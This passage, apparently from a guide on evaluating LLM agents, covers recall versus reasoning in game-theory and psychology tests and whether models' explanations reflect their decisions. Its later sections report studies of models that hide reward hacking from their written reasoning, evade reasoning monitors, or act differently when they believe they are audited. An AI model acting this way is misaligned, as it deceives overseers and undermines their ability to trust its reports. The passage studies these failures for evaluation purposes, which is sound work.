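The failure also depends on the prompt. In *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the two-player game. It chose 0, the dominant choice, in 2 of 100 games with a plain prompt, and in 52 of 100 when the prompt also asked what kind of situation this was, what kind of person the model was, and what such a person should do. The questions may have led the model to work through the rules or to recall the published answer.

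### Effects that appear when the experiment has a name

Psychology experiments raise the same problem, because the training text describes both the procedure and the expected result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran 41,904 trials across seven experiments to try to separate a model's own tendencies from its knowledge of the experiments. Each experiment had one version that named it in the prompt and another that presented it as a routine task. Each also had a textbook version and one with the same structure but invented content.

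One of them was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without a persona:

| | People | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: share of wrong answers copied | 37% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 39% |
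| Framing: extra preference for the sure option when described as a gain | 50 points | 2 points | 2 points | 62 points | 79 points |
| Anchoring: how far estimates move towards an arbitrary number (1 = all the way) | 0.49 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost: extra willingness to continue a failing project after spending money on it | 35 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |

The model showed conformity and framing effects only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conformity test, it often stated the correct answer but then went along with the group. A tester who used only one version of the prompt would have concluded that the model gives in to social pressure if that version named the experiment, and that it doesn't if the name was left out.

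Naming the experiment does not have this effect on every model, however. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment, and Bose ran the other experiments only on gpt-oss-120B. When given a warm persona that valued group harmony, the larger Llama model did conform in 46% of trials that used the named textbook experiment, but in only 4% of trials with invented content. That drop suggests the model was recalling the textbook case, though the invented task was also harder for the Llama models.

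The framing effect was larger with invented content than in the textbook version, which is puzzling because a model repeating the textbook result should have shown the opposite. Bose points out that the model may have learned that people in framing experiments prefer the sure option when it is described as a gain, and may follow this general script in any story. This is again a learned type of solution, and inventing a new story doesn't rule it out. The experiment's name could also work as an instruction, since telling a model that it is in a conformity experiment hints at what to do. Bose suggests giving experiments the wrong name to separate these possibilities, but has not yet done so.

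Anchoring didn't depend on the name. The arbitrary number didn't affect the model's answer when the model could recall the true quantity, but the model adopted that number when the quantity was invented. This may be rational, because the prompt contained no other information in the invented cases.

In a fifth experiment, on favouritism towards one's own group, the model refused to take part in up to 24% of trials, and the rate varied so much between versions that the remaining answers are hard to compare. The scoring program at first recorded these refusals as broken replies because it didn't recognise the curly apostrophes in them. The other two experiments didn't work. In one, the persona alone determined the answer. In the other, each agent had to say how many others shared its preference, but the others were copies of the same model.

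### Defecting in the last round

Repeated games can also test for recall, because the right choice can depend on how many rounds remain. In the public goods game, each of four players gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who contributes one token loses 0.6 overall, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. In the last round, a player who cares only about its own tokens should contribute nothing. If everyone foresees this, nobody has a reason to build goodwill in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this *backward induction*.

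Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether models reason this way. Teo tested 360 combinations of six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), with and without instruction training, five temperatures, two levels of numerical precision, and three prompt framings. These models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

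The largest instruction-trained model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game could continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed end. The smaller models contributed about the same in both cases. Even when the prompt explicitly stated that it was the last round, the largest model contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a level of cooperation suited to the type of game and doesn't reason backward from the last round.

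That is a reasonable guess, but a model that values sharing would also contribute in the last round. Teo also takes the models' flat or slightly rising contributions as a sign that they don't update their beliefs, since people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round. But each group consisted of copies of one model. If each copy matches what the others gave, contributions can stay flat even though every copy is updating.

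The largest model also chose 44.44 in the guessing game at every temperature. The lack of variation suggests memorisation, but the model could also have calculated 44.44 by multiplying 100 by two-thirds twice, as in the elimination argument above. People average about 37, and Teo puts the models in Alekseenko and colleagues' study at around 18.

Newer and larger models don't all behave like Qwen 2.5. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports 51,906 trials with 25 models in 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, some models cooperated to the end, some defected only in round ten, and some defected from the start.

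Defecting only in the last round can be an excellent strategy. With the payoffs shown earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1), against an opponent that cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Always cooperating earns 30, and always defecting earns 14. But a model could also have learned this well-known pattern from its training data. To check, a tester could shorten the game to seven rounds, or announce in round four that the next round will be the last. An agent that keeps track of when the game ends should then defect in the new last round.

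### Four controls for recall

No single test can rule out every kind of recall. Testers mainly use four controls:

| Control | What it makes unlikely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the same problem as a different story | Recall triggered by familiar names and wording | Seeing through the disguise and recalling the solution |
| Generate payoffs at random | A memorised answer to this exact case | A learned type of solution |
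| Change the payoffs so that the right answer moves | Repeating the familiar answer | A learned type of solution that covers both cases |
| Register predictions for games nobody has played | Copying published results, or choosing the prediction afterwards | A general rule learned from similar games |

A disguise often fails to hide the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports a test of models on Nim with rewritten rules, including one version told as a story. Each model played 100 games per version. Frontier models stayed at or near perfect play throughout, but summaries of the models' reasoning show that most of them still recognised the game as Nim. Their success therefore doesn't show whether they reasoned or recalled the binary rule. Better evidence comes from a disguised version of tic-tac-toe, where models played well even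 though fewer summaries named the game. (A model may recognise a game without mentioning it, so even this is not conclusive.)

A disguise can also change the problem by accident, as it did when Trencsenyi and colleagues moved the guessing game's range from 0–100 to 100–200. They subtracted 100 from the new answers, compared them with answers to the original game and took larger differences as a sign of worse generalisation. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally did worse than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the same reasoning can produce different results in the two games. A player who expects the average to be in the middle of the range would answer two-thirds of 50, or about 33, in the original game and two-thirds of 150, or 100, in the new one, which becomes 0 after the subtraction. A better sign of poor generalisation is that Sonnet more often gave numbers outside the permitted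 range.

### Randomly generated payoffs

Nobody is likely to have published the solution to a table of random numbers. Here is one such game, in which the numbers are the row player's gains and the column player's losses:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | −1 | 3 |

A row player who always chose the same row would be easy to exploit. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top 40% of the time and the column player chooses Left 50% of the time. The row player then gains 1 per round on average, whichever column the other player picks.

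Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, generated games like this in several sizes and asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for both players' probabilities. An answer counted as correct if the amount the two players could gain by changing their strategies, added together, was less than a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. The model had four attempts at each game, and the researchers scored the best one:

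| Share of games solved | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Always choosing the action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Giving every action the same probability | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

Nie and colleagues say that the untrained model answers textbook games perfectly, and conclude that it recalls their solutions. Its low scores on random games do show that it couldn't compute equilibria under the test's conditions. But random games differ from textbook games in more than familiarity. The prisoner's dilemma has a one-word answer, "defect", whereas a random game often requires exact probabilities for both players. The model also had to give these probabilities in a strict format with no room for written reasoning. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a readable answer only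 8% of the time, so we can infer almost nothing about its reasoning from its near-zero scores.

Difficulty is another problem, because larger games are harder. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people also find best responses less often as games become more complex. The study compares models with people on all 144 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4. Few of these games are famous, so a tester can compare well-known and obscure games of the same size.

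The trained model solved only 33% of 5 × 5 games on the first attempt, but it had never seen a game of that size in this training, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers. Nie and colleagues also embedded 3 × 3 games in 12 × 12 tables by adding actions that a rational player would eliminate. The trained model solved 95% of these games but only about 1% of ordinary 12 × 12 games, which suggests that it could ignore the added actions.

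### Payoffs that move the right answer

A simpler check is to change the numbers in a famous game so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. In the two-player guessing game, for example, a tester could change the target from two-thirds of the average to four-thirds. The higher number then always wins, so the dominant choice moves from 0 to 100, and a model that has memorised "choose 0" will make the worst possible choice.

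Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of changing a game's payoffs and changing its labels. They tested several Claude models, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. In one experiment, they kept the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma but called the actions "stag" and "hare", after the stag hunt. In another, they used the payoffs of the stag hunt, where the best response to cooperation is to cooperate. The stronger models still performed well with the new labels, while Mistral Large became less consistent. The models differed more when the payoffs changed. Many moved towards cooperation, but some did so late, and Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often failed to reach the best joint outcome.

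This caution may be the result of sound reasoning. In the stag hunt, mutual hare-hunting is also a Nash equilibrium, so an agent that expects its partner to hunt hare does best by hunting hare too. A game with only one right answer would be a clearer test.

Georgousis and colleagues' version of rock–paper–scissors comes closer to this. Normally, the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. They tripled the stakes when rock meets paper, which changes the equilibrium to 60% scissors and 20% each for rock and paper. A player who sticks to thirds would lose an average of two-thirds of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper, or 16 points over a 24-round game. Many models still stayed close to thirds, as if they were playing the familiar game.

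To detect this mistake, testers need to look at how often the models chose each action. The models' scores against one another can't be used to detect it, because two perfect players would also average zero. Small differences between models are uncertain too, since most games were repeated only five times.

### Games that nobody has played

A model can't recall the results of an experiment that no one has run. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) started with 121 games that people had already played. In every game, mutual cooperation paid 10 and mutual defection paid 5, while the payoffs for cooperating alone and defecting alone varied. They then widened the range of those two payoffs to produce 441 games, 320 of which were not in the original experiment. They publicly registered a plan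 to test the models' predictions of human behaviour with a new experiment on people, but the study doesn't include that experiment, so we don't yet know how accurate the predictions are.

On the original games, Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rates correlated at 0.89 with people's, and Qwen2.5 7B's correlated at 0.93 with the Nash equilibrium. Cera Palatsi and colleagues argue, correctly, that the models can't have memorised results for the new games, but a model could still apply a simple rule to them. In both sets of games, Llama usually cooperated when a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as a lone defector. Successful predictions of people's choices would show that such a rule describes people well, but not that the model works out each game.

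The researchers also found that words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" led models to recall familiar games instead of examining the payoffs. They replaced these words with neutral ones and revised the prompt in other ways until the answers looked plausible. The neutral words are a useful control, but revising a prompt until the answers look right risks the hidden design described earlier, and registering the study afterward doesn't remove that risk.

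Once the 320 games and the results of people playing them are public, future models may train on them, so a tester who wants to reuse this control will need new games.

### Unfamiliar problems and human pattern matching

These failures mostly involve small or older models, and some newer models have done well on a game whose solution is unlikely to be in their training data. Zhang and Sarkar invented the game, Ring 11–20, for their study, and two of their four models chose the right number more than 85% of the time when the prompt described the opponent. Memorised answers can't plausibly explain those scores, although the prompts gave the models a lot of help with the method.

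Requiring a model to reason without patterns may also be unfair, because people may not reason that way either. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday events. One question asked whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder when somebody turns on the stove. People often got this wrong, although they did very well when the soup was on the stove. Overall, people answered 71% of the questions correctly, and the questions they found difficult were also difficult for many models. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they were given the questions they had missed again, so carelessness is not the whole explanation.

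Studdiford and Lupyan then altered the activity of individual units inside models. Units that responded to the particular content of a question contributed more to human-like answers than units that responded to its abstract structure. They couldn't do this with people, so the evidence that human reasoning works the same way is indirect. The strongest models were also more accurate than people and less like them, with DeepSeek R1 scoring 90% and GPT-5.2 scoring 87%. Still, if a person who confuses two similar situations can count as reasoning, one such mistake doesn't prove that a model is only recalling.

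### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that recognises the game Nim still has the goal of winning and now knows a good method, but an agent that recognises a psychology experiment may adopt a new goal, such as behaving like a typical participant, or may decide that the outcome doesn't matter because nothing is at stake. Bose cites research in which reasoning models refused more requests when they seemed to believe they were being audited, and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they took the situation to be unreal.

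For the depositor, a tester could compare three prompts with the same payoffs and the same 5% risk of failure. One mentions a bank-run experiment, one mentions an unrelated experiment, and one reads like an ordinary request from a customer. In all three, an agent that maximises expected money would leave the money in the bank. If the agent withdraws only when the prompt mentions bank runs, it is probably imitating what it has read about them, and the tester has learned little about what it would do with a customer's savings.

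## What an agent's explanation can show about its decision

Asking the agent why it withdrew is easy, since language models will explain almost any choice at length, and many write out their reasoning before they choose. It is harder to judge how much of what they write to believe.

The agent that always picks the first option in the prompt answers STAY when staying is listed first and the bank has a 5% risk of failure. If a tester asks why, it may well reply that staying pays 102.25 on average, which is more than 100. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't explain the agent's choice, because the agent would have withdrawn if withdrawing had been listed first.

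Someone who reads this explanation might conclude four things from it, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim about the explanation | Evidence for the claim | Could this agent's explanation pass? |
|---|---|---|
| It is plausible | Readers who know the subject find it convincing | Yes, the arithmetic is right |
| It agrees with the choice | The reasons in it lead to the action the agent took | Yes, 102.25 is more than 100 |
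| It predicts other choices | Readers forecast the agent's choices in related cases better with it than without it | Only if the better option usually comes first |
| It names what caused the choice | Changing the factors it cites changes the choice, and changing other factors does not | No, because swapping the order changes the choice |

Most of these distinctions come from *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), which is about language models that explain people's choices. Wang distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it, and argues that the usual evidence supports only the first two. Agreement with the choice has its own row because testers often check it, as when they compare stated beliefs with actions in Ring 11–20.

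Wang also suggests comparing an explanation with a simple baseline, such as a system that predicts the choice and then adds a persuasive story. If the baseline would do equally well on a test, passing that test doesn't show that an explanation tracks the source of the decision. A tester can easily build such a baseline for an agent by giving a different model the prompt and the choice and asking it to write the reasons.

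Plausibility is the weakest of the four claims, partly because it depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patient may find a medical explanation convincing when a doctor can see that the reasoning is flawed. It also cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

### The shoppers and the stockings

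People can be wrong about the reasons for their own choices too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers favoured the one on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had mattered when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the processes behind their judgements, so they give a reason that would plausibly explain the choice. Wang cites later experiments in which researchers secretly switched the outcome of a choice and people still gave convincing reasons for the switched outcome.

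The shoppers were not lying, and a model that gives a false explanation isn't necessarily lying either. It has learned to explain choices from text written by people who often didn't know why they had chosen. The researchers could tell that the shoppers were wrong only because they knew that the four pairs of stockings were the same. A tester needs similar knowledge about a language-model agent, and can get it by introducing a known cause for the agent's decision.

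### Planting a cue

The tester adds something irrelevant to the prompt and checks whether the explanation mentions it. For the depositor, it could be the sentence "Of the two words, I like WITHDRAW better." The tester runs a set of cases at a 5% risk with and without the sentence and checks whether the depositor withdraws more often with it. The tester then counts how many of the explanations for withdrawing mention the sentence.

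The count needs a correction because the agent would have withdrawn in some cases even without the sentence. Suppose it withdraws in 10 cases out of 100 without the sentence and in 40 out of 100 with it, and 8 of those 40 explanations mention the sentence. The sentence accounts for about 30 of the 40 withdrawals, so the agent has acknowledged the sentence's influence in at most 8 cases out of 30, or 27%, rather than 8 out of 40, or 20%.

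This kind of test became well known through *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks. Their cues included worked examples whose right answer was always option A, and a remark from the user suggesting an answer. The cues reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported the answer favoured by the cue, only one mentioned the cue.

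*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with models trained to reason at length. It used six kinds of hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier one in 426, because the cues and the counting rules were different. The same researchers also trained a model on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks its written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

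Small recent models still often fail to mention what influenced their answers. In Luo, Nahian and colleagues' *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 22.5% of the time, and Gemma-4-12B 12% of the time. When the prompt told the models to ignore any opinion that the user expressed, these rates fell to about 2% and zero, although the hints still changed some answers. Perhaps mentioning a hint would have meant admitting to using it against instructions. An owner who tells an agent to ignore something may therefore remove it from the agent's explanations more than from its decisions.

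Sometimes the cue is already part of the case. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Matton and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It favoured the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it favoured the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations often cited skills and age but never gender. Someone who saw only one version would have had no reason to object to the explanation, because an employer could reasonably prefer an older nurse for experience or a younger one for problem-solving.

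Luo and colleagues call an explanation *incomplete* if it omits something that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites something that did not. Planting a cue tests only for incompleteness, and only when the cue influences the agent's answer. If the agent ignores every cue, the tester has no explanations to check.

### Editing the written reasoning

An explanation that comes after the choice can't have caused it, but written reasoning might have, because the model computes its answer partly from that text. A tester can change the text and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the depositor's agent writes that the risk is 5%, that staying therefore pays 102.25 on average, and that this is better than 100. There are several possible edits:

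- Cut the reasoning off after the first step and make the model answer at once.
- Change 5% to 30% in the reasoning but not in the prompt, and let the model continue. Staying would then pay 88.5, so an agent that relies on its reasoning should withdraw.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length.

If the agent answers STAY after every edit, it probably didn't need the text.

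*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of tests for whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out. Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning than smaller ones, presumably because they could already answer more of the questions without it.

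Neither outcome shows whether the reasoning faithfully explains the decision. An agent that ignores the edits might have done the same calculation internally, in which case the text was accurate but unnecessary, or it might have used the 5% risk still stated in the prompt. An agent that follows the edits might have written one-sided reasoning because of a cue it never mentioned. The models in Turpin and colleagues' experiments often produced arguments for the answer that the cue favoured, so their reasoning could have contributed to the answer without revealing the cue's influence.

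### Tasks that need written steps

The difference between science questions and algebra suggests when written reasoning deserves more trust. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that only justifies an answer from reasoning that does the computation. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps, those steps have to be in the text in some form, so a reader can learn what they were. The paper reports that models had trouble hiding what they were doing in such tasks unless they had a lot of help.

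A tester can find out whether an agent needs written reasoning for a task by running the task with and without it. Gemma appears to need it for the protein game from the earlier tests of Bayesian updating, since it got the probabilities right only when it could write out its reasoning. Its written reasoning in that game is therefore better evidence of how it reached its answer than a paragraph about why it prefers to stay in a bank at a 5% risk is of how it made that choice.

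But this argument covers only the steps that are hard for a model. Preferring the first option, or the word that the user likes, takes no working out, so a model can do it without writing anything about it. An agent could faithfully write out a long calculation of p and still use p in a way that depends on an irrelevant cue.

Models also need written steps for fewer tasks than before. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that problems are harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. A tester who has shown that one model needs its written reasoning for a task should repeat the check on the next model.

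### A penalty on the reasoning

A developer who finds a model planning to cheat in its written reasoning might want to penalise such plans. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly.

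According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

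Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and their number also grew by 26%. The totals would be:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| End of training | 80 | 46 | 126 |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%. A monitor that searched for hacking-related terms would have shown a 61% improvement while the model's behaviour was getting worse.

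Google also looked at a similar run with the reasoning hidden. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change in the other one. Both runs were small experiments, so the exact percentages may not apply to the training of a commercial model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

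Training can have this effect even when nobody penalises the mention of shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which open models learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks. Some runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from how it wrote before training. In those runs, the models learned to exploit these flaws while their written reasoning described solving the problem properly. A likely reason is that the original models would have written about solving the problem, so the penalty favoured such text whatever the model was doing. A tester who wants to rely on written reasoning therefore needs to know about every penalty used in the model's training, including those unrelated to honesty.

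### Removing a cited factor

A tester can check whether an explanation is unsound by removing a factor it cites. For example, if an agent writes that it withdrew because of a regulator's warning, the tester removes the warning and runs the case again. If the agent now stays, the warning made a difference.

If the agent still withdraws, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have had more than one sufficient reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States that has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal by the family's assets, which is a true reason, but the family would still be refused if it reduced its assets and applied again.

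The models in this study explained the decisions of rule systems rather than their own, so Arunkumar could calculate the effect of every fact exactly. In cases with several reasons for refusal, 17,859 explanations cited at least one reason in full. In 37% of those, the applicant would still have been refused after changing everything the explanation mentioned.

The depositor's reasons can overlap, as rules in a prompt can. If the regulator's warning and a fall in the bank's credit rating would each raise the risk above 9%, removing only one won't change the agent's decision to withdraw. The tester therefore has to remove them one at a time and then together. If the agent leaves its money in only when both are gone, its explanation was right to cite the warning but left out the credit rating.

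Herrewijnen and colleagues describe further problems with removing text. A model may fill in the missing information from its general knowledge, and models sometimes still report the sentiment of a text after researchers have deleted every word that expressed it. The odd text left behind can also make a model refuse to answer. Replacing the warning with a neutral sentence about the bank is safer than deleting it. Both versions need to be run repeatedly because the agent's choice may change by chance.

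Luo and colleagues combine the tests for incomplete and unsound explanations into one score. For each factor in a question, they measure how much changing it shifts the answer and how often the explanations cite it, then correlate the two. A perfect score is 1. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.27 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.34.

They also propose a remedy, a program that deletes from the prompt everything the explanation did not cite and then asks the model again in a new chat. With it, the scores rose to 0.87 and 0.92. The program makes the choice fit the explanation, rather than making the explanation describe the original choice better. That may suit an owner who wants a nurse's gender to play no part in hiring. For a tester, though, the scores measure the model and the program together, and the model alone would still be influenced by whatever its explanation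 left out.

### Explanations as predictors

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help somebody predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
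2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same data, which differs in at most two features.
3. A predictor, which is also a language model, forecasts the first model's answer to the similar case, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it.
4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The researchers then calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

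gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3. A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means they made predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and moral dilemmas. Five models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a gain of 11% to 36.5%). The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the model's written reasoning instead of the explanation it gave to users.

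The researchers also tested the simple alternative that Wang describes, using explanations from other models that had given the same answer to the same question. These helped less than the model's own explanations, even when the other model was stronger, so the benefit didn't come only from having a sensible argument to read.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to self-knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues are sceptical that models have any, since a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate view of that process. The results could also arise without self-knowledge. A model that has learned to associate age strongly with heart disease will probably give age more weight in its answers and mention it more often in its explanations. The explanations would then be informative about the model's habits even if it couldn't introspect. Which account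 is right makes little difference to someone who only wants to predict the agent.

About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, explaining that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Such cases seem unusual, though. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's sex or race did not make misleading explanations more common, while changing their education made them about 1.4 times as common. Mayne and colleagues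 conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

Explanations look much worse in tests with planted cues. Mayne and colleagues argue that these tests will stop being informative as models become too capable to fall for the cues, which is a good reason to have a test that doesn't depend on failures. But when Luo and colleagues applied the same prediction test to questions where a hint had changed the answer, the gain was −0.08 for Qwen3.5-9B and −0.19 for Gemma-4-12B. The Qwen result could be due to chance, but the Gemma result probably isn't. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Luo and colleagues tested small models and only used questions where the hint had mattered. Explanations can be useful on average and still mislead when a hidden influence decides the answer, which is when an agent's owner would most want to know.

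An explanation can also predict an agent's choices without identifying their cause. Suppose an agent withdraws from a bank whenever the bank's report contains the word "warning", and explains each time that the risk is high. Banks with warnings usually are riskier, so the explanation will predict most of the agent's choices. The prediction fails only when the tester gives the agent a warning that carries no information, as in the placebo condition described earlier.

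### Counting reasons with a second model

Researchers with thousands of transcripts commonly ask a second model to label the reasons in each one and report how often each reason appears. The study of similarity scores in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, counted the reasons agents gave in their written reasoning. A typical result might be that an agent cites the risk of failure in 90% of its explanations and other depositors in 20%.

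Those percentages measure what the explanations mention, which a good labeller can identify quite accurately. Arunkumar had two models extract the facts cited in 2,000 explanations, and the models' agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the main labeller and a human on 200 explanations was 0.83. But agreement between labellers doesn't show what caused a decision. Careful readers would agree that GPT-3.5 never mentioned gender when it chose between the nurses, whether or not gender affected its choice.

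Counts of rare reasons need special care even as counts of mentions. Suppose a labeller finds 90% of the explanations that cite a rumour, and wrongly marks 5% of those that don't. If 2% of the explanations really cite a rumour, the labeller will report

0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%

More than two-thirds of these labels are wrong. A check against human labels should therefore measure agreement for each reason separately, since good overall agreement can hide a high error rate for one reason.

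The question the second model is asked also matters. When Arunkumar asked judge models whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, they approved nearly all of them. A strong judge, asked instead whether acting on an explanation would change the outcome, identified most of the explanations that would not.

Asking for reasons can also change the choice. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which a request for an explanation made models' answers less accurate. In the two-player guessing game, by contrast, extra questions about the situation made Claude 3.7 Sonnet far more likely to choose the dominant number. If an agent withdraws 30% of the time when it only has to choose and 50% of the time when it has to explain itself first, the labelled reasons apply to the choices it makes after explaining, but the owner may be using it without asking for explanations.

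If a tester asks for the explanation after the agent has chosen, the request doesn't affect the choice. But the model can then generate a reason to fit the choice it has already made, much as shoppers did when asked why they had picked one of several identical pairs of stockings. Asking before the choice avoids this problem, but the request may change what the agent chooses. The tester can check for such a change by running the same cases without asking for an explanation.

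### Reading and changing the model's activity

While processing a prompt, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. In principle, these could show what an agent was responding to even when its explanation doesn't. The simplest method is a *linear probe*. The tester records the activations in many cases where p, the probability of failure, is known, fits a linear formula that predicts p from them, and tries the formula on new cases. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about p.

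A probe that detects the risk in the agent's activations doesn't show that the agent uses this information. A probe could probably also detect whether the prompt is in French, which we hope doesn't affect whether the agent withdraws. To show that a quantity drives the choice, the tester has to change how the activations represent it. For example, the tester can leave the risk in the prompt at 5%, shift the activations to what they would be at 30%, and see whether the agent withdraws. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) applies this approach to willingness to take risks in lotteries and altruism in the ultimatum game, and compares it with the usual method of describing a persona in the prompt.

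In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation* (2026), Ma studied a model that played the Dictator Game as various characters. Ma found how the model's activations change when one characteristic changes, such as from male to female. Making that change to the activations while the model was deciding could substantially alter how the characteristic was related to the amount the model gave. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone would provide, because the intervention affected the choice.

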